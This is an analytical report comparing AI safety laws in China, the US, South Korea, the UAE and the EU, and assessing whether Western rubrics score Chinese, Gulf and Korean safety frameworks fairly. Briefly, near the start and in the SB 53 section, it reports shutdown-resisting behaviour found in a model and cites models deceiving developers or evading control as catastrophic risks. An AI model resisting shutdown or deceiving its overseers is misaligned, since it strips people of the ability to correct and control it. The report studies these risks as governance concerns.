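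Concordia AI found the shutdown behaviour in DeepSeek V4 Pro two months later, so the warning applies to Chinese models too. TC260 also warns that developers of open models can't repair every copy once the safety mechanisms have been removed or weakened. This is the main weakness of relying on a registered chatbot's filters.

TC260's principles name catastrophic risks but don't specify which test result should stop a developer from releasing a system. In them, TC260 promises to take timely measures against risks to human survival and to "actively study" shared guidelines for catastrophic risk. The word "study" suggests that it doesn't have such guidelines yet.

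#### Voluntary, but a yardstick

In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says that Framework 3.0 doesn't bind companies but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. In the Chinese version of the interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen concludes that companies should measure themselves against it first.

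The national standard on generative AI is voluntary on paper, but a company that ignored it would struggle to register a chatbot. Framework 3.0, which is also voluntary, could become binding in practice in the same way if regulators built its passages on deception and shutdown into the security assessment. Its current general wording would make that difficult, because an official can check whether a model meets a 95 percent refusal rate but not whether a company has paid enough attention to deception.

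Chinese officials acknowledge that testing is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that there is an urgent need to fill gaps in regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Another official described a system that combines company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. This system could become strong, but assessors would still need a catastrophic-risk standard to apply.

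### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies mainly to "large frontier developers". A company counts as one if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. A large developer must:

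- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, follow it, and review it every year;
- publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days;
- publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, including a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments;
- send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

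California requires developers to report critical incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Guidance from China's TC260 describes much the same behaviour but only warns developers about it.

The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Even for the smallest company the duty covers, that is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

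SB 53 also leaves the most important choices to the company. It in effect makes a company's safety commitments legally binding, but a developer can satisfy much of the law with high thresholds and modest safeguards, as long as it describes them honestly and follows them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that new legislation increasingly uses company frameworks to hold developers to account. How well this works depends on the quality of the frameworks.

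### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes "in detail" how they test for catastrophic risks from misuse or loss of control. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

The act was weakened before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In exchange for signing it, the governor obtained amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet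 bind any developer.

### The federal government

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department group to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* concludes that pre-empting these laws generally requires an act of Congress. Congress could still pass one, and courts could strike the laws down, so an analyst should check for new federal legislation and rulings before relying on SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

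A second executive order, issued in June 2026, deals with frontier models directly. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a classified benchmark that national security agencies will use to decide when a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The order encourages developers of such models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. It does not require developers to take part or to publish anything, and it sets no penalty for refusing.

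The order concentrates on cyberattacks, so it might not cover a model that is dangerous only in biology. Because the benchmark is secret, developers can't include it in a public framework, and outsiders can't tell whether a model has reached it.

The government's main technical evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it test advanced models, but it can't block a release. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations while they put the order into practice. CAISI has since published an assessment of Kimi K3, so any complete pause must have been short.

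The US can restrict a model without any general AI law. Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department used export-control law in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because of concern that adversaries could get round its safeguards. Developers would struggle to plan for such orders, though, because they can't know in advance which result will lead to one.

### South Korea and the UAE

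The stricter of two relevant sets of duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to developers of the largest models. If a system used at least 10²⁶ operations in training and meets further conditions on how advanced and risky it is, its developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

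The catastrophic-risk duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act are legally binding, but they may not apply to any South Korean developer yet. When the act took effect in January 2026, officials didn't think any domestic model met the conditions. The training-compute threshold is as high as California's, and Naver isn't known to have trained a model that reaches it.

The other duties apply to "high-impact" AI, the category behind Naver's "special domain". Operators must manage risks, protect users and provide human oversight. They need only make an effort to assess the impact on people's basic rights, so the assessment does little to make up for the missing safety case in Naver's framework. Fines can reach 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

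The UAE has no general AI statute. It has a 2024 charter of AI principles, which is guidance, and data protection laws that cover some uses of AI. Neither requires G42 to test for dangerous capabilities or publish a framework. G42's most demanding outside duties may instead come from the US government, which approved exports of advanced chips to G42 in November 2025 on the condition that it meet strict security and reporting requirements. Those requirements protect the chips and limit who can use them, but G42 is left to manage the dangers of its own models.

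### When EU rules reach these developers

The EU AI Act applies to any company, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Publishing a model's weights for free can count as placing it on the market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

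The training computation of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was roughly a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Researchers estimate training computation by multiplying a model's active parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. DeepSeek-V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A successor trained with a few times more computation would exceed the EU threshold but remain far below California's.

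EU law requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model weights. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, is a voluntary way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. Signatories write a safety framework and report the most serious incidents quickly, within two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

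No Chinese, Gulf or South Korean company was among the Code's first signatories in August 2025, but the Code may still explain the form of DeepSeek's document. Signatories must give the full framework to EU officials but publish only a summary, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. DeepSeek published a summary that uses the Code's vocabulary, plausibly to prepare for European regulators, though a company with many foreign users might have done the same without legal pressure.

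### Does regulation replace a company framework?

If a developer in China found that its new open-weight model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, it would have to keep such answers out of its public chatbot. The Interim Measures would not require it to register the weights, and Framework 3.0 describes the risk but sets no threshold. If the developer were DeepSeek, its own policy would be the main written constraint on publishing the weights.

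In California, a large developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it released the model. The release would be illegal only if the developer's framework ruled it out or the developer lied about the risk. So there too, whether the release is legal depends on the company's own framework.

Written rules understate the Chinese state's power. Officials can informally question a company's managers, demand a test or stop a launch, and few Chinese executives would refuse. This probably makes China better able than the US to stop a release it already knows to be dangerous. But Asia Society finds that Beijing still lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks, so officials would depend heavily on what the developer had chosen to test to learn of a danger.

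Regulation therefore replaces company policy on content, where China's rules are much stricter than America's. For catastrophic risk, a developer in China needs a detailed framework more than a developer in California does, because less law covers that risk in China. The table shows state rules and company promises as of December 2026. The promises come from individual developers or joint pledges and don't cover every developer in a country.

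| Duty | China | United States | South Korea | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test content before release | Binding law for public chatbots | Company promise | Company promise | Company promise |
| Test for catastrophic abilities before release | Company promise (DeepSeek) | Binding law in California, using the company's own tests | Binding law for the largest models | Company promise (G42) |
| Give the government access before release | Binding law for public chatbots, mainly on content | Official guidance (June 2026 order) | Nowhere | Nowhere |
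| Report incidents | Binding law for illegal content and cybersecurity; otherwise guidance | Binding law in California; New York from 2027 | Binding law for the largest models, as part of risk management | Nowhere specific to AI |
| Assess catastrophic risk | Official guidance, without thresholds | Binding law in California; New York from 2027 | Binding law for the largest models | Company promise (G42) |
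| Publish a framework | Company promise (Seoul signatories) | Binding law in California; New York from 2027 | Company promise (Seoul signatories) | Company promise (Seoul signatories) |

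## Whether Western scoring methods assess these frameworks fairly

In July 2026 a panel of experts gave DeepSeek an F for its safety framework. The company had not yet published one, and did so five months later. China already had binding AI rules that covered part of what a framework would contain. An assessor who scores only company documents will miss those rules, but giving full credit for them may reward a company for duties that don't cover the most dangerous risks.

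### Where the rubrics come from

A rubric is a fixed list of criteria that an outside assessor uses to score frameworks. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga and colleagues proposed seven criteria with grades from A to F, but did not apply them to any company. They counted four companies with a framework and another 13 that had promised one at Seoul. Naver seems to have been among the 13, although it had published its framework three months before the paper came out. Alaga and colleagues may not have known about it, or may have thought it didn't meet their definition of a framework.

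SaferAI, the French nonprofit that advised G42, has applied a much longer rubric. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most harm it will accept, such as a number of deaths for biological risk. A firm promise scores higher than "we may consider". The scoring excludes model cards and research papers, partly because large companies publish far more of them than small companies do.

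The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, is broader, and only four of its indicators concern frameworks. The institute took those four (risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance) from SaferAI, which also supplied much of the evidence. The institute's own panel sets the grades, but a company's poor results in both assessments are still not fully independent of each other.

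Both rubrics also resemble European rules. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria are similar to parts of the EU's Code of Practice. This similarity probably helps DeepSeek more than Naver, because DeepSeek's policy uses much of the Code's vocabulary.

Academic scoring of Chinese developers has mostly covered subjects other than safety frameworks. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, for example, scores what DeepSeek discloses about its models. It gives DeepSeek 0 on how it acquires training data, although it quotes the company's statements about web pages, e-books and licensed data. A partial answer can therefore score 0, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a developer disclosed nothing.

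### G42 and Naver under SaferAI's criteria

SaferAI has scored both G42 and Naver. The Future of Life Institute has scored neither.

| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| G42 (third) | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Naver (eleventh) | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

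G42 scored higher than Meta (21 percent) and Google DeepMind (20 percent), and only Anthropic scored higher than G42 on governance. This is weak evidence that the rubric does not penalise companies for being non-Western, because SaferAI helped write the G42 framework it was scoring. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and checked one another's scores, but they all did the work while at SaferAI, so an outside scorer would have been better for G42.

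SaferAI closed its assessment before February 2026, so its 10 percent score for Naver must be for the 2024 framework, which the company has since replaced. Version 2.0 might score higher on governance and lower on identification, since its English text no longer mentions loss of control. If the scorers read the 2024 framework in English, the translation may have raised Naver's score, because its promises were stronger than those in the Korean text.

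### The index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It chose the companies mainly by their models' rank on a public leaderboard in April, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Three Chinese developers qualified, but none from the Gulf or South Korea did.

Seven reviewers assigned the grades. Six work in North America or Britain, and the seventh is Yi Zeng, who leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The grades were then averaged on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

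| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Framework published by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The order near the bottom of the index isn't very stable. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), 1.02 in the institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) that December, and 0.47 in July 2026. The last change, a fall of 0.55, is larger than the gap between DeepSeek and Z.ai in the July 2026 edition. The institute added two indicators and a reviewer between the last two editions, so some of the fall may come from the change in method.

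### How the grading sheets treat Chinese rules

In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet on risk identification had only "No safety framework publicly found" for each Chinese company. By July 2026 the institute had added extracts from the Chinese industry commitments, with a note that they were "just for reference". The extracts made little difference to the grades. DeepSeek stayed at F and Z.ai at D-, while Alibaba Cloud rose from F to D-. The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud some credit for having dedicated safety teams, and one dismissed the commitments as "generic".

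The institute also summarised Chinese regulation for reviewers who might not know it. For risk identification and treatment, it marked national binding rules as not applicable and described a voluntary standard on risk management instead. This is mostly reasonable for catastrophic risks, but less so for treatment, because Chinese law requires a public chatbot to block illegal content, which would include instructions for making a weapon.

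The governance summary has a clearer gap. It lists local rules in Shanghai and Shenzhen as not applying to the three companies, which are based in Beijing and Zhejiang, and again marks national binding rules as not applicable. Yet China's ethics review measures apply nationwide and require many AI companies to have an ethics committee. A reviewer who relied on the summary would have missed this duty, the most relevant Chinese one in the domain.

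Western rules are easier to find in the sheets. The institute quotes the EU's Code and state laws from California, New York and Illinois next to the indicators. It told reviewers to treat these as context, not as a marking scheme, but a reviewer would naturally compare each company with the quoted text.

The reviewers gave the Chinese companies some credit for Chinese regulation. The institute writes that each Chinese company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". It doesn't say how much credit the reviewers gave, and outsiders can't work it out because they chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential.

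### The case that the rubrics are unfair

The index's indicators on voluntary cooperation seem the hardest to defend. There are five:

- reporting to the G7's Hiroshima process
- signing the EU's Code of Practice
- signing the Seoul Commitments
- answering the institute's own survey
- endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

None of these initiatives is Chinese, and China isn't a member of the G7. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that the Chinese industry commitments of December 2024 "closely mirror" the Seoul commitments. A scoring method that gives companies credit for signing the Seoul commitments should therefore also give credit for signing the Chinese ones.

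The effect on the overall score is small, though. These five indicators make up half of one of the six domains, or about a twelfth of the total if every indicator in the domain counts equally. Even a full extra grade point for the whole domain would raise DeepSeek only from 0.47 to 0.64, still just below xAI.

A second complaint is that both rubrics reward one kind of document, the safety framework. SaferAI reads only frameworks, so it can't credit a duty that exists only in law. The index gives a company an F for frameworks if it has "no credible framework", even if regulators test its chatbot before every launch.

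SaferAI's criteria for risk treatment include protecting weights from theft, filtering answers and monitoring use, none of which helps much once a developer has made its weights public. A low score for an open-weight developer is partly correct, since users of a downloaded model lack those protections. But a fair rubric would also give substantial credit for measures taken before release, such as DeepSeek's tests of models without guardrails and its separate approval for open weights.

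The wording of a secondary source can also distort a score that depends on how firm a promise is. According to the summary attached to Phoenix Technology's report on DeepSeek's policy, L3 weights may not be released "in principle" (原则上) unless there is a safety margin. The report itself leaves out "in principle". A scorer who relied on the summary could give the rule a lower score for being discretionary, based on a phrase that may not be in DeepSeek's text.

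### What the companies have said

None of the Chinese or Gulf companies is known to have published a direct reply to its score. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud didn't answer the institute's 2026 survey, and neither did xAI or Mistral. Z.ai answered it and described a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff who work on "immediate product safety", such as preventing jailbreaks. That work is useful, but it doesn't show how the company would handle a model with catastrophic abilities.

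DeepSeek has defended its record in more general terms. Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* quotes the company as saying that it "has always prioritised AI security". In the document Chow describes, DeepSeek says it aims to promote "technological inclusivity through openness, transparency, and security", and presents the disclosure as protecting users' right to know. In the December 2026 policy, DeepSeek similarly argues that open weights increase transparency and strengthen society's defences (Yicai's Chinese report gives the fullest account of this).

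DeepSeek seems to see transparency mainly as letting people inspect and use the model, while the rubrics measure transparency about the company's decisions. Both kinds matter, and a developer can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, but nobody outside the company could read its rules for releasing them until December.

An anonymous reader makes the most direct objection in a comment under the article by Elmgren and colleagues. The article reported that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of Chinese commitments. The reader called this "highly misleading", arguing that the second round was a plan for future work, which companies could hardly have signed yet. The comment also links to a CAICT page where, the reader says, DeepSeek and others explained in July 2025 how they had carried out their first-round commitments.

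An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but an assessor should check this one because doing so is easy. The institute's framework sheets quote the commitments without mentioning any reports on how companies carried them out. If the CAICT page has the details the commenter describes, the sheets left out some of the best Chinese-language evidence.

G42 and Naver don't appear to have commented on SaferAI's scores.

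### Why the low grades may still be right

The questions behind the rubrics aren't especially Western. Any company that builds a dangerous product needs to know what could go wrong, how much risk is too much, what to do about it and who decides. The voluntary Chinese standard in the institute's sheets has articles on governance, risk identification, treatment and monitoring, which closely match the index's four framework indicators.

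xAI and Mistral failed overall while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud narrowly passed, so the grades don't divide neatly by country either. Mistral, a French company, got an F for its framework even though its jurisdiction has stricter rules on catastrophic risk than China does. The institute didn't attribute any of Mistral's score to European regulation, so the panel may have been more generous to the Chinese companies on this point.

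SaferAI gives every company a low score. A company that combined the best provision from each of the twelve frameworks would score only 51 percent. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they use an aspirational standard, so Naver's 10 percent looks less damning next to Anthropic's 34 percent than it does alone.

When a company's safety tests are private, it is fair for a reviewer to mark the evidence as "not found". Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* traces the report of DeepSeek's internal testing to unnamed sources and notes that the scope and timing of the tests are unknown. Even if the evaluation was excellent, a reviewer who gave DeepSeek credit for it would have to give the same credit to any company that claimed to have done secret tests, which would make the index worthless.

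### Scoring DeepSeek's policy twice

The grades below are illustrative, as the institute's panel hasn't graded DeepSeek's new policy. The grades use the panel's scale, on which a C means a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance. The first column counts only what the published accounts report from DeepSeek's summary. The second adds binding Chinese law, but not voluntary standards or TC260's guidance.

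| Indicator | Text alone | With binding law | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | C+ | C+ | DeepSeek names four risks and considers tendencies as well as abilities, but has no known process for finding new risks. The law concentrates on content. |
| Analysis and evaluation | C | C | DeepSeek has tiers and red lines, but the tiers move with competitors and the margin is internal. The law sets no threshold for catastrophic risk. |
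| Treatment | C- | C | DeepSeek tests without guardrails but names few security controls. The law makes it block illegal content in its chatbot. |
| Governance | C- | C | A committee must approve riskier open releases, but no audit or appeal is known. Ethics rules add an outside member and a two-thirds vote. |
| Average | 1.93 | 2.08 | |

Crediting the law raises the grades for treatment and governance by one step each and leaves the other two unchanged. The average rises by only 0.15, from a C- to a C, and another assessor could easily grade any of these a step higher or lower. The higher governance grade is especially uncertain because the ethics rules may not cover decisions to release a finished model.

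Publishing the policy raises DeepSeek's score much more than crediting the law does. The policy's text alone raises its grade in this domain from an F to a C-. If its grades in the other five domains stayed the same, its overall score would rise from 0.47 to between 0.67 and 0.79. The range is wide because an F can stand for any average below 0.7. Crediting the law as well would bring the overall score to between 0.70 and 0.82. In either case, DeepSeek would pass xAI but remain below Alibaba Cloud's 0.87.

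This suggests that undercounting Chinese law wasn't the main reason for DeepSeek's F. The company had no published framework, and the law contains little about the risks a framework covers.

Consistency also requires crediting American companies for their duties under American law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents and protects some whistleblowers, and both provisions directly concern catastrophic risk. xAI's governance score would probably rise, since the institute's reviewers found its framework lacking in governance provisions. Crediting every company's legal duties could therefore widen the gap between the US and Chinese developers.

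### What a fairer rubric would do

A better rubric would score whether someone performs a function, wherever the duty is written down. For example, it would check who outside the launch team can stop a release, rather than whether the framework names a risk officer. A company could cite its own policy, a law or a contract with an outside assessor.

The assessor would then record the source of each duty. A legal duty is harder for a company to drop, while a company's own promise may be much more specific. A few entries for DeepSeek might look like this:

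| Question | Answer | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse to release L2 or L3 weights? | The ethics committee | Company policy | Found |
| Must DeepSeek test open-weight models without guardrails? | Yes | Company policy | Found |
| Must its public chatbot block instructions for weapons? | Yes | Binding law | Found |
| Must it tell a regulator about a dangerous unreleased model? | Unknown | Unknown | Not found |

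Score tables should have a separate column for missing evidence, because an average doesn't show it. Suppose a rubric has 60 equally weighted criteria, and an assessor finds evidence on 30 of them, with an average score of 40 percent. Counting the other 30 as zero gives an overall score of 20 percent. Reporting 40 percent on the half that the assessor could check would be more informative.

If assessors ranked companies by score alone, a company could raise its score by publishing only its strongest provisions. Assessors should therefore show the share of criteria with evidence next to every score, and they shouldn't rank a company that leaves half of the criteria unaddressed above one that addresses them all with modest results.

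Assessors could fix several smaller problems quickly. They could score hosted services and open weights separately, have someone fluent in the original language check the original text, and let each company correct errors before publication. SaferAI could ask another organisation to score G42. The Future of Life Institute could publish the average grade for each indicator, which would show how much credit its reviewers give for regulation without revealing individual reviewers' grades.
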